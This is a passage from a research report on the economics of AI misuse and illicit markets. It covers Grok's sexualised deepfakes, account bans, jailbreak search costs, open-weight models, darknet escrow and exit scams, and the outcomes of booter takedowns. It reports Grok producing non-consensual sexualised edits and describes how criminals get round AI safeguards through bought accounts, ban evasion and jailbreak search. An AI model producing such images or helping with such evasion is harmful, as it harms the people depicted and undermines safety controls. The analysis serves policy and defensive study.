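The paywall reduced the number of images considerably, according to Conger and colleagues. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate, the total fell by 78%. But subscribers paid nothing extra for each additional image. The standalone Grok app also remained free, so users could avoid paying by switching to it.

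The share of images that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards. This inference is reasonable, because a paywall alone would reduce the number of images but not necessarily change what they showed.

These figures cover public posts on X, not the private versions of Grok. AI Forensics reports that people were using the separate Grok Imagine tool to make far more explicit images and videos. After X announced its restrictions, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok produced sexualised edits for 45 of their 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a later round. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, so effective safeguards were possible.

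Months later, NBC News found dozens of new sexualised images of real women posted to X within a month. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes the same problem in June. NBC's search does not show how many such images exist, but public production on X had probably fallen far below its January peak. How much of that production moved to the private tools is unknown.

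Regulators have been slower. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January and was still gathering evidence in October, when it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. The European Commission had not decided its own case by 3 December, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). She writes that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and questions whether Europe needs new rules when it has not enforced its existing ones.

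An EU rule that took effect on 2 December bans AI systems whose purpose is to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making such images (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). A developer that leaves out safeguards therefore risks breaking the law even if it never advertised the tool for this purpose.

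If the make-or-buy reasoning is right, some nudify apps should have lost customers to Grok that January. The counts of Grok's images don't show whether this happened, because they include no data on the apps' sales.

### Account bans and identity checks

A developer can also ban users who misuse its model and require new users to prove who they are. A banned user needs another account, and the cost this adds to each job depends on how many jobs the user can complete before each ban.

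*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for small tasks, gives a rough idea of what an account costs. Eight job offers involved credential or account fraud, with median pay of $13 per worker. Another four offered a median of $60 an hour to rent a person's identity. These are advertised rates, and there are too few to establish a market price.

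A $13 account adds 13 cents to the cost of each job if it lasts for 100 jobs, but $13 if the developer bans it after one. Catching misuse early can therefore raise costs more than making accounts slightly harder to open.

Bans also make jailbreaks more expensive to find. In the random search by Timm and colleagues, about one combination in 56 was universal against Gemini. If each account lasted ten attempts before being banned, a criminal would lose about six accounts for each universal jailbreak, adding $78 to the $278.

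On the forums that Hughes and colleagues study, people buy and sell ways to evade bans, much as they once did for social media accounts. Since January 2026, members have also talked more about phone farms (large sets of phones controlled by one person) and about routing traffic through home internet connections. They use both to get around technology companies' limits on devices. Much of this discussion concerns bots, so it is only indirect evidence about AI accounts. It also comes from people who kept trying, so we can learn little from it about how many gave up.

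The cost an identity check adds depends on its design. A check that accepts a photograph of a passport may add little more than the $15 OnlyFake charged for a forgery. A live video check is harder to pass, though the Shandong group's 80,000 accounts show that it can still be passed. Neither check helps when criminals use genuine customers' keys, as Storm-2139 did.

An identity check may still put people off by connecting their requests to their name. Hughes and colleagues note that police could use chatbots to watch what users do, and that forum members know this. For someone who fears arrest or exposure, the risk of being identified may matter more than paying another $15. Strict checks also push some honest users who lack the right documents towards resellers.

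### Do open-weight models make safeguards pointless?

Open-weight models limit how far any of these measures can raise the cost of misuse. A buyer who could do the job with an open model at a cost of s will not pay a seller more than (1 − f)s − h, where f is the share of sellers who cheat and h is the trouble of buying, in dollars. If s is $40, one seller in five cheats and h is $5, a seller can charge at most $27. If tighter safeguards push a seller's costs above that, the buyer will use the open model instead, and the extra safeguards will not prevent the misuse.

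This objection is strongest for sexual images. Cui and colleagues think image models such as Stable Diffusion and video models such as Wan have increased the threat. Refusals by Grok or ChatGPT make little difference to a skilled maker who has these tools.

But Grok's users made 4.4 million images in nine days, even though free image models had been available for years. That so many people used another tool without effective safeguards suggests that open models had not already made misuse as easy as it could be. Most of these people had presumably never installed an image model, and would not have done so to put a stranger in a bikini. For such people, s is high even though the software is free.

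The EU's new ban relies on a similar distinction. It covers tools built to produce such images, tools with inadequate safeguards, and systems that can foreseeably produce the images without "significant technical modification". The ban's effect on developers of open models will depend heavily on whether adding a LoRA counts as significant.

For hacking, the open models that forum members tried up to 2025 were a poor substitute for the mainstream ones, so safeguards on mainstream models had more effect. The gap between them has been shrinking. By November 2026 the NCSC was citing cheap, capable open models as one reason attacks had become less expensive. Safeguards on the best models may therefore only delay such misuse until open models catch up, though the delay gives defenders time to fix their software.

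The effect of a safeguard also depends on what the misuse is worth to the buyer. An extra $50 in cost would deter many people who want to humiliate a classmate or a stranger, but not a fraudster who expects to take $40,000 from a victim. Hughes and colleagues recommend that companies keep strengthening safeguards, and consider harassment a more urgent concern than traditional cybercrime. They also warn that specialist sellers with enough time and motivation will get around safeguards or retrain models, and that better model design alone will not stop them.

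## How do illegal markets keep trust, and what do exit scams do to them?

Specialists who can get around a model's safeguards usually sell to strangers under false names. If a seller takes the money and sends nothing, the buyer can't sue, and few buyers would go to the police because they would expose their own part in an illegal deal. Buyers therefore pay less than they would to somebody they trusted, and some sellers decide that the price is too low to be worth delivering what they sold.

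### Why honest sellers leave

The economist George Akerlof described the problem using second-hand cars. A seller knows whether a car is a bad one (a "lemon") but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once the good cars leave the market, the average car is worse, and buyers lower their offers again.

Herley and Florêncio's *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* gives an example in which this destroys the market completely. Put into dollars, sellers own goods worth between $0 and $100 to them, spread evenly, and each item is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $60, only sellers who value their goods at less than $60 will sell. Those goods are worth an average of $30 to the sellers and $45 to a buyer, so a sensible buyer won't pay $60. If the price drops to $45, more of the better goods are withdrawn,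 and the average value to a buyer falls to $33.75. At any price, the goods on offer are worth on average only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody trades, even though every item is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Herley and Florêncio applied this argument to the public chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers in the 2000s. Some traders, called "rippers", took payment and delivered nothing. In one exchange, 40,000 financial accounts with a face value of $10 million were priced at less than $500. They argue that the price was low because such goods were easy to get but hard to turn into cash, and because every buyer had to allow for the risk of meeting a ripper.

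Digital goods carry further risks for buyers. A seller can sell the same stolen login to several people, who then race to use it, and some phishing kits secretly sent the data they collected to the kit's author. Buyers of AI misuse face the same risks, because a thief can sell one stolen API key many times and the operator of a dark AI service can read everything its customers type.

Criminals who work repeatedly with the same partners avoid most of these losses. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected a two-tier economy, in which organised groups trade privately and newcomers encounter rippers in the open channels. Fraud groups that buy face-swapping software fit this pattern, as researchers rarely see them on public hacking forums.

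But open markets worked better than the argument implied. Silk Road, a drug market that anyone could join, opened in 2011 on the darknet, which users reach through software that hides their location. The FBI estimated its sales at about $200 million in under three years. Buyers sent money to strangers because the site gave them reasons to expect delivery.

### Reviews, deposits and escrow

Reviews are the simplest remedy. A seller with hundreds of good reviews can charge more and will lose future sales by cheating, so the reviews are worth more to the seller than the price of one order. This works only if the seller keeps the same identity, which darknet sellers prove with PGP, an encryption program that lets the holder of a secret key sign messages so that anyone can verify them. But new sellers have no reviews to lose, and an established seller who plans to retire can take a last batch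 of orders and deliver none of them.

Guarantee marketplaces use deposits to discourage new sellers from cheating. *The Tudou Succession* (d'Eon, 2026) describes how each seller must post a bond in USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, before opening a channel under the marketplace's name. The operator can seize the bond if the seller cheats. The bond deters cheating only while it is larger than what the seller could steal, so it protects a seller's first few customers better than it protects a large number waiting at once.

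With escrow, the operator holds the buyer's payment until both sides confirm the deal, and decides who gets the money if they disagree. If a job is priced at $20, each attempt takes $5 worth of the buyer's time and effort, and half of sellers cheat, escrow lowers the average cost of a successful job from $50 to $30, because the buyer loses only the $5 when an attempt fails. A 4% commission adds 80 cents.

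That calculation depends on the operator judging disputes correctly, which is difficult for AI goods. A buyer can keep a copy of a finished video and claim it never arrived. A stolen account may work when the buyer confirms delivery and stop working the next morning.

The operator also vouches for sellers by deciding who may use its name. Some guarantee marketplaces allow a seller to work on only one of them at a time, according to IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026). Tajin Group, which sells phishing and money laundering services, followed this rule in 2026 when it closed its business on Dabai Guarantee before opening on Xinbi Guarantee. The rule makes expulsion more damaging, because the seller has no shop on another marketplace.

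Buyers who use escrow no longer have to trust each seller, but they do have to trust the operator, who now holds everybody's money.

### When the operator runs

An operator will stay honest for as long as honesty pays better than theft. Suppose a market sells S dollars' worth of goods a week, holds each payment for T weeks and takes a share c as commission. Let r be a weekly rate that combines the operator's preference for having money now with the risk that the market closes in any given week. An operator who disappears takes S × T. One who stays earns c × S every week, and that stream of income is worth c × S / r today. Running is more profitable when S × T is larger than c × S / r, which simplifies to:

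T > c / r

A market with $1 million in weekly sales and two weeks' escrow would hold $2 million of other people's money. With a 4% commission, it would earn $40,000 a week. At a combined weekly rate of 3%, those future commissions would be worth $40,000 / 0.03, or about $1.33 million. The operator would therefore be roughly $670,000 better off running away with the escrowed money than keeping the market open.

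Sales cancel out of the formula, so a large market is no safer than a small one. The length of escrow matters much more. In this example, the operator would stay if the market held payments for one week, because $1 million is less than $1.33 million. A site that sells files can use much shorter escrow than one that ships drugs, since the buyer can check a file within minutes.

The table starts from the same invented market and changes one or two things at a time.

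| Situation | Money held | Value of future commissions | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady sales, rate of 1.5% a week | $2 million | $2.67 million | Stay |
| Steady sales, rate of 3% a week | $2 million | $1.33 million | Run |
| Rate of 3%, but sales growing by 1.5% a week | $2 million | $2.67 million | Stay |
| Rate of 1.5%, sales doubled for two weeks only | $4 million | About $2.67 million | Run |

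Police can move a market from the first row to the second without acting against it directly. An operator who thinks arrest has become more likely expects fewer weeks of commission, so stealing the money in escrow becomes more tempting. The third row shows why a growing market can be trustworthy under the same pressure, and why an exit scam becomes more likely when growth ends. In the last row, police have closed a rival and its customers have arrived all at once. If the operator expects them to leave again, their arrival doubles the money available to steal but adds little to future income.

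The formula leaves out running costs and the chance to open a new market under another name, both of which make staying less attractive. It also leaves out the risk that users will retaliate if operators steal from them. When the drug market AlphaBay went offline in July 2017, some users suspected an exit scam and threatened to publish the operators' identities (Fortune, 2017).

### Abacus and the summer of 2025

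Abacus Market's last month looks much like the bottom row of the table. In 2024 Abacus had 70% of the trade on Western darknet markets that accepted Bitcoin, according to ForkLog's *Abacus Market Suspected of $12 Million Exit Scam*. In June 2025 European police seized Archetyp, an older drug market, and arrested its administrator. *Darknet Trading Platform 'Archetyp Market' Shut Down* (Riehle, 2025) reports that Archetyp had about 3,200 sellers and more than 600,000 users. Its customers moved to Abacus, whose monthly sales reached a record $6.3 million.

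By late June, users were complaining that they could not withdraw their money. The administrator blamed a denial-of-service attack and the extra traffic. AMBCrypto, citing the blockchain analysts TRM Labs, reported that daily deposits fell from an average of $230,000 in mid-June to $13,000 by 10 July. The site went offline that month.

Customers behaved like depositors in a bank run. Once they expected the operator to leave, they stopped sending money, which reduced the operator's future commissions and gave the operator even less reason to stay. A rumour can therefore destroy a market even if its operator had not planned to leave.

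If the $12 million in ForkLog's headline is right, Abacus held the equivalent of nearly two months of sales at its record rate, far more than two weeks' escrow. Customers may have kept large balances on the site, and the total would have grown as withdrawals stalled and deposits kept arriving. The estimate could also be too high. TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* calls an exit scam the likely explanation but does not rule out a secret police seizure. The Archetyp operation may have triggered the exit, though the timing alone can't prove it.

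### What happened after earlier closures

Researchers can study displacement unusually well on darknet markets because the listings, seller names and reviews are public. Police seized Silk Road in October 2013. Within six weeks, the number of dealers on one rival had doubled and on another it had more than quadrupled, according to research cited by Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*

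Soska and Christin tracked several markets from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare sales across the trade before and after a closure. According to Décary-Hétu and Giommoni's summary of Soska and Christin's 2015 study, a surviving rival soon absorbed a large part of Silk Road's sales after the site closed. A second police action in November 2014, Operation Onymous, reduced sales significantly, but the two largest remaining markets were growing again within weeks. Soska and Christin called the effect of takedowns "mixed at best". Reason's *After Silk Road, Online Illicit Marketplaces for Drugs and Weapons Grow* quotes their conclusion that closing Silk Road had given rise to a whole system of competing markets.

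Décary-Hétu and Giommoni looked at Onymous more closely. They used copies of pages from five markets, which an independent researcher had collected between January 2014 and March 2015 and which covered 7,280 dealers. Police seized three of the markets, but not Agora or Evolution. The researchers counted active dealers, listings and prices, and used customer reviews to estimate sales.

Sales fell for nine weeks, including on the two markets that police had not acted against, then recovered and passed their earlier peak. Average weekly price changes stayed below 2%, so anyone watching only prices would have missed the police operation. This is another reason to be cautious about using price indexes to measure AI safeguards.

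The table shows how many of the dealers active in the five weeks before the operation were selling on Agora or Evolution afterwards.

| Where the dealer had sold before | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 8% |
| Only on markets that stayed open | 75% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 89% |

Few dealers who lost their only market seem to have moved to another, yet total sales recovered. This is partly because the researchers could follow only dealers who kept the same or a similar name, so those who took a new name or went to a smaller market would look as if they had retired. But many may really have retired, and the remaining dealers may have served their customers. A market can replace lost sellers without any of them moving, which matters for AI services because a new seller can start with a web page and somebody else's model.

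The collection tool captured zero to four snapshots of the markets a week and often missed pages, so the researchers avoided formal statistical tests and relied on longer trends. They also had no unaffected markets for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the nine-week dip the police caused.

By the end of the study, Evolution had 72% of all reviews. *Drugs & The Internet*, a bulletin from the Australian drug research centre NDARC, reports that Evolution's operators then disappeared with up to $12 million of customers' bitcoins. As with Archetyp and Abacus a decade later, a police operation pushed trade to a surviving market whose operators apparently stole the money. In both cases, the theft did damage that the police alone had not done.

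*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), by ElBahrawy and colleagues, analysed Bitcoin transactions rather than web pages to see what users of 31 large markets did after unexpected closures between 2013 and 2019. Total trade fell only temporarily each time. Users who moved to another market were more active than those who didn't, and they tended to choose the one with the most trade and the most users in common with the old market. This method can trace payments even when people change their names, but it can't use their profiles to tell buyers from sellers. ElBahrawy and colleagues left it to later research to establish whether users respond differently to scams and police raids.

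### AlphaBay and the police-run Hansa

In 2017 police tried to exploit this migration. The FBI took down AlphaBay after Dutch police had secretly taken over a rival market, Hansa, and kept it running. *Lost in the Dream?*, by van Wegberg and Verburgh, explains that the agencies chose this order because they expected AlphaBay's users to move to Hansa, where Dutch police could collect data on thousands of them before closing the market.

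The plan depended on users not knowing what had happened to AlphaBay. A week after it went offline, they were still arguing about whether its operators had run off or police had seized the servers. At that point users can't tell an exit scam from a seizure or a technical fault, and they move to the next market as usual.

Users draw different lessons from the three kinds of closure once they know what happened. After an exit scam, they know that one operator was a thief, and they can choose another. After a seizure, they know that police can find a market's servers. Covert control is harder to guard against. Hansa seemed to be working normally while police held the escrow, so any market that is still open might also be under police control.

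It also makes a good reputation risky to keep. A seller who uses the same name and PGP key on a new market keeps their reviews, but police can connect the new account to everything they recorded on the old one. Starting again under a new name is safer, but buyers then can't tell the seller from a scammer.

An early study of sellers who moved to a third market, Dream, found some evidence of this dilemma. TNW (2017) reported that 54% of those who came from AlphaBay or Hansa had kept their username and PGP key. After police revealed that they had been running Hansa, many more sellers appeared on Dream with no history. Some may have been beginners, but if most were established sellers using new names, they had lost the reviews that let buyers recognise them because of the operation.

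Sellers' fear of being traced doesn't seem to have lasted. Archetyp encouraged sellers to link their accounts to profiles on earlier markets with PGP-signed messages. When police seized it in 2025, sellers were back on forums within hours, proving who they were and telling customers that business would continue, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. Eight years after Hansa, these sellers evidently feared losing their customers more than being traced.

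### Huione, Tudou and Xinbi

Guarantee marketplaces have handled far more money than the darknet drug markets, and their sellers include suppliers of AI fraud tools. Haotian AI, the face-swapping company, advertised on Huione Guarantee. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that sellers on Xinbi offered deepfake technology as well as money laundering and stolen data. The totals below are estimates of all transactions on each marketplace, of which AI tools were probably a very small part.

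| Marketplace | Estimated transactions | How it was disrupted | Latest known position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | $27–31 billion | Telegram removed it in May 2025 | Closed | d’Eon; Reddick |
| Tudou Guarantee | About $12 billion | It wound down in January 2026 | Rivals run many of its old channels | d’Eon |
| Xinbi Guarantee | At least $24 billion | US sanctions and seizures in September 2026 | Main channel offline in September; operators planning to continue | Reddick |

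On 1 May 2025 the US Treasury named Huione's parent company a primary money laundering concern, and on 13 May Telegram shut down both Huione and Xinbi. d'Eon counts more than 30 successors that competed for the displaced sellers. Xinbi returned within days. Transactions on Tudou, in which Huione's parent already owned 30%, rose about seventyfold.

The number of Tudou's users only doubled in the same period, according to Security Affairs' *Telegram-based illicit billionaire marketplace Tudou Guarantee stopped transactions*. If both figures are roughly right, the average user was moving about 35 times as much money as before. This suggests large money launderers moved first, which would match the finding that the most active darknet users are the ones who migrate.

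US authorities cut Huione's parent off from the American financial system in October 2025. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced the seizure of a cloud computing account that the parent's subsidiaries had used.

Tudou closed more quietly, effectively ending transactions in its public Telegram groups in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). Its gambling business continued, so the operators may have wanted to quit fraud but stay on Telegram. D'Eon found that much of Tudou's trade moved to Xinbi, although American Banker's *$12 billion crypto scam market Tudou shuts down* described the collapse as a significant disruption to the infrastructure behind pig-butchering scams.

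Tudou's operators also seem to have sold the business instead of running an exit scam. Three rivals claimed to have bought Tudou's assets. One says it paid 5 million USDT for the main channels and more than 1,800 sellers' groups, and d'Eon thinks this was most likely a genuine sale. The buyer renamed the channels and kept more than 570,000 members, who had not chosen to join the new marketplace. The other two rivals claimed many of the same groups, and one of them could show no evidence that it owned any.

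An operator who can sell a market's name has less reason to ruin it by stealing. But after a sale, customers can no longer tell from a familiar name who holds their money. Individual sellers trade names too. Recorded Future's *Tajin Group* (2026) reports that criminals on these marketplaces increasingly buy and sell Telegram usernames and anonymous phone numbers.

On 9 September 2026 the United States sanctioned Xinbi, which then had more than 4,600 sellers. Authorities took $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets and obtained a warrant to seize its Telegram channels. Tether, which issues USDT, froze the money, including $12 million in two wallets that Xinbi used to collect sellers' payments.

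Xinbi has handled an average of roughly $15 million a day since it opened in 2022, so the authorities seized only three or four days' worth of trade. The damage to trust may be greater. For a seller whose money is frozen, the effect is the same as an exit scam, and an operator who wants to steal can now blame Tether for the missing money. Xinbi told its users that it would move to USDD, a cryptocurrency that is harder to freeze. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, which helped with the seizure, expects Xinbi to try to relaunch but thinks sanctions will make this very difficult.

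### Are small AI sellers vulnerable to distrust?

Unlike Xinbi, most sellers of AI misuse hold no escrow. Their customers pay them directly and lose perhaps $10 or $100 if something goes wrong. No single theft can bring down the trade, because there is no shared pool of money to steal.

Nudify apps are especially well protected against the lemons problem, which Akerlof described in used-car markets, where buyers can't judge quality before paying. The apps' free trials let buyers see the result first. An operator can still cancel credits that customers have paid for, as one leading app did, but those customers can then try a rival for free.

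Resold accounts are much more exposed to scams, as the fake offers of Claude access show. If Herley and Florêncio are right, account sellers who deliver what they promise will increasingly deal with people they know, and the public offers will get worse. Researchers could then see a market full of scams while the real trade continued in private. Custom deepfakes fall somewhere in between, because a maker can send a short sample but the buyer still has to trust the maker to finish.

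Police could add to the distrust by posing as sellers, as they have done with decoy booters. If the share of sellers who cheat rises from 30% to 60%, the average cost of getting a working $10 service goes from about $14 to $25, which could put off a casual buyer. For a $2,500 face-swapping package, the cost rises from about $3,600 to $6,250, which a fraudster can still afford.

Established sellers can also outlive the marketplace that vouched for them. Haotian was still launching new services in April 2026, eleven months after Telegram removed Huione. By then it had a known product and its own Telegram presence, and customers could find it without a guarantor. A new supplier would have found it harder to persuade a scam compound to pay $2,000 in advance.

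## What did the takedowns of DDoS-for-hire sites achieve?

DDoS-for-hire sites, or booters, are the best-measured comparison for markets in AI misuse because researchers can count the attacks without the sellers' help. By contrast, when police close a seller of fake nudes or face-swapping software, nobody outside the trade can count what the remaining sellers deliver. Booters' customers also resemble many buyers of AI misuse, since they are unskilled, pay for subscriptions advertised from a few dollars a month and often wrongly believe they are acting legally.

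In the kind of attack most closely associated with booters, the booter sends small requests to badly configured machines across the internet and forges the victim's address as the sender. These machines, called reflectors, then send much larger replies to the victim. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs about 100 honeypots, decoys that look like reflectors but don't pass the traffic on. The researchers count an attack when a honeypot receives at least five packets aimed at the same address, with no gap of more than 15 minutes between packets.

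A honeypot can show which country the victim is in, but not the customer's country. Researchers use the victim's country as a rough guide to the customer's, because many attacks are on rival gamers and online games usually match players within one country. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) cites data from one DDoS-for-hire site, in which 48% of attacks on the Netherlands came from the Netherlands.

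Attack counts are also more reliable than booters' advertisements. For *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues bought attacks and aimed them at their own equipment. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), a summary by Kopp, reports that one booter charged $19.83 for its basic service and $178.84 for a premium one. The premium service promised at least 80 gigabits of traffic per second but peaked at about 20.

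### Arrests and the December 2018 takedown

Arrests of booter operators have had little effect on the number of attacks. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, examined honeypot data from June 2016 to January 2019. Police made 45 arrests in five campaigns during that time. Three of those campaigns, which accounted for 38 of the arrests, brought no measurable change in the number of attacks. In chat channels, customers told one another that the FBI had no interest in people like them or no power in their country.

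In April 2018 police closed Webstresser, then the most widely used DDoS-for-hire site, and arrested four people linked to it. Attacks worldwide fell by about 21% for three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in retaliation against the Dutch police who made the arrests.

Broader actions had longer effects. In October 2016, after a warning from US law enforcement, the administrator of Hack Forums closed the section where booters advertised, and attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 web domains belonging to eight working booters and arrested three people. Attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks, according to *Booting the booters* (2019), an earlier paper from the same research group.

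The FBI mainly tried to pressure server managers, who maintain the servers that launch attacks. Collier and colleagues interviewed nine booter providers and found that few people do this work because it is tedious and earns little respect. Most small booters buy attack power from larger ones and resell it. One provider got 70% of its power from other sites. After the 2018 seizures, some server managers quit, and the booters that depended on them could no longer launch attacks. Paying customers accused these booters of running a scam.

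But most of the trade moved to one large booter outside the United States, which soon accounted for more than 60% of the attacks that booters reported on their own websites.

Kopp and colleagues found less evidence that the operation helped victims. They studied 122 days of traffic at an internet exchange and two internet providers. Traffic to reflectors fell significantly around the time of the takedown, but traffic from reflectors to victims did not. Honeypots record only the requests sent to reflectors, so the Cambridge figures may overstate how much relief victims got. However, the three networks they studied carry only part of the world's traffic. The team also found that one seized booter had a spare domain ready, which was among the million most visited websites within three days.

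### Can a search advertisement prevent an attack?

In December 2017, a year before the FBI operation, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) began a much cheaper campaign. Until June 2018 it bought Google advertisements, shown to people in the UK aged 16 to 24 who searched for booters, warning that using one was illegal. In January 2018 the advertisements appeared about 12,700 times and drew 517 clicks, but an NCA officer told Collier and colleagues that people did not have to click, because they would already have seen that the police were paying attention.

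Attacks on UK targets had been rising steadily but levelled off during the advertising campaign, which cost a few thousand pounds. The slope of the trend fell from 2.9 to 0.1, while attacks on the United States kept growing. Collier and colleagues think UK attacks levelled off instead of falling because the advertisements reached newcomers, who search for a booter, but not existing customers, who already have one. The effect seems to have disappeared soon after the campaign ended.

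Other countries copied the idea with less success. Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. For each, they compared the change in attacks on that country with the change in similar countries without advertisements. Attacks fell by 36% during Portugal's campaign and rose by 30% during one of the Dutch campaigns. The other five changes ranged from a 27% fall to a 14% rise, and none was statistically significant. In Norway, Google cut the campaign short by suspending the advertiser's account for supposedly breaking its rules.

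These results make it less likely that advertisements alone explain the British result, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. At around the same time, NCA officers were visiting young people at home to warn them and inviting some to workshops. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the visits, or the combination of visits and advertisements, may explain it. A court also sentenced people behind vDOS, a large booter, four days after the campaign began, but any effect on UK attacks lasted only about three weeks.

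### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Some of the researchers who later evaluated the operation had helped prepare it by testing booters every week and ranking them by size. Vu and colleagues also hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites.

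Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most kept almost the same domain name but changed the ending, for example from .com to .net. Their operators announced the new addresses on Telegram and added free days to customers' subscriptions to make up for the interruption. The other 23 never returned. Two openly gave up and the rest disappeared quietly.

The seized sites that returned at new web addresses attracted 80–90% less traffic than before. Some customers may not have seen the new address, and others may have been frightened by the police notice or found another booter. About a quarter of the internet addresses used to visit the seized sites were used to visit more than one of them, so some customers already knew of alternatives.

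In May 2023 police seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters. Nine of the 11 had already had domains seized in December. This time every booter returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. Operators had also become less dependent on American companies, which had registered 88% of the domains seized in December but only 69% of those seized in May.

Attacks fell after the December seizures but were back to their earlier level about six weeks later. The seized booters had not won back their customers. Two big booters, which together accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both rounds but grew no faster than before. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to small new booters. After 2018, by contrast, a single large site had taken over most of the trade, which gave police an obvious next target.

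### How far did attacks fall?

Attack numbers rise and fall for many reasons, so a lower count after a seizure isn't enough to show that it worked. Vu and colleagues used an interrupted time series. This method fits a curve to the weekly counts, allowing for long-term growth and seasonal patterns, and then measures how far the counts departed from the curve after an event. In simplified form:

log(expected attacks) = baseline + trend + season + β × D

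D is 1 in the weeks when the takedown is assumed to have had an effect and 0 otherwise. Because the equation uses logarithms, the takedown multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^β, so β is not itself a percentage.

After December 2022, attacks recorded by the Cambridge honeypots were 39% lower than the model would otherwise have predicted (β = −0.4991; e^(−0.4991) = 0.607). The 95% confidence interval for β runs from −0.972 to −0.026, which corresponds to a fall of between 62% and 3%. The data therefore provide just enough evidence that attacks fell, but are too imprecise to establish whether the fall was large or trivial.

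Collier and colleagues estimate a coefficient of −0.393 for the December 2018 operation, which converts to a 32% reduction in attacks. Their table of results by country also gives 32%, although they write that the reduction was 39%.

Vu and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other sources. The first was AmpPot, a separate network of honeypots. The second was a set of alerts that Netscout, a company that sells protection against DDoS attacks, collects from its customers' networks. These alerts cover attacks over TCP as well as UDP, the protocol that reflectors rely on. The third was the number of attacks that each of 207 booters claimed to have launched, which the researchers recorded by visiting the sites every Monday.

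The table shows all the coefficients converted into percentages. It includes Christmas 2021, when there was no major takedown. "Not sig." means the change was not statistically significant.

| Data | December 2022 takedown | May 2023 takedown | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots | −39% | +27% (not sig.) | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | −43% | −33% (not sig.) | +24% (not sig.) |
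| Netscout, UDP attacks | −16% | +3% (not sig.) | −18% |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | −1% (not sig.) | +3% (not sig.) | −20% |
| Booters' own counts | −13% | 0% (not sig.) | −9% (not sig.) |

The last column gives reason to doubt that police action caused the whole fall in December 2022. In the Cambridge honeypot data and Netscout's UDP data, attacks fell about as much the year before, when police had done nothing comparable. The model's monthly seasonal terms can't show how much of the 2022 fall was seasonal, because the two years of data contain only two Christmases and the model gives each its own effect.

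Vu and colleagues argue that the takedown probably contributed to the fall in attacks in 2022, since all four sources show a significant fall that year and only two show one in 2021. They treat their estimates as an upper limit on the takedown's effect. AmpPot provides the best evidence that the takedown had an effect, because it recorded no dip in 2021. In the other sources, the fall in UDP or total attacks was at most four percentage points larger in 2022 than in 2021.

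Police often time takedowns for December, when they expect more attacks because children are at home playing games. This makes sense for protecting victims, but it makes it hard to tell whether takedowns work, since attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. The May 2023 operation avoided this problem, and no source shows a significant change after it. But it was much smaller, and most of the operators it targeted had recent practice at recovering.

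The researchers also chose the start and end of each effect partly by testing which dates fitted best, and this makes an effect easier to find. Collier and colleagues went further and looked for unusual drops first, then checked which events they matched. The largest drop in their model, 40% over eight weeks, began around the sentencing of people involved in Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. But they found no discussion of sentencing in the booter chat channels, and suspect other causes, such as large booters closing temporarily, explain some of the falls around court cases.

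Even on a generous estimate, the takedown prevented only about 4.5% of a year's attacks, or a little over two weeks' worth. This assumes that it alone reduced attacks by 39% for six weeks. The booters' own counts give 1.5%. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the research team on Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that short disruptions are still valuable during school holidays. It also says that the police would have achieved something if booters stopped being a casual tool for teenagers and became a niche service for committed criminals.

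### Decoy booters and the fear of being caught

Before the December 2022 seizures, the NCA set up several fake DDoS-for-hire sites that looked real. Visitors who registered then saw a message saying that they were breaking the law, and officers visited a few of them in person. The NCA's main aim, unlike that of the Dutch police at Hansa, was to make customers distrust DDoS-for-hire sites in general.

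The fake sites received about 7,000 visits over two months. On their busiest day, 30 December, they had about a third as many visits as all the seized booters and their replacements combined. Interest fell after about a week. Once the NCA revealed the scheme in March 2023, anyone who read the news knew that a working booter might be run by the police.

The people the NCA wanted to reach were fairly easy to identify. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, the network darknet users rely on. Experienced criminals would usually take more care. An email from the police may shock a teenager who has taken no precautions. A former booter provider told Collier and colleagues that he quit after US law enforcement sent him a message, and that he thought many people would see such a warning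 as a second chance.

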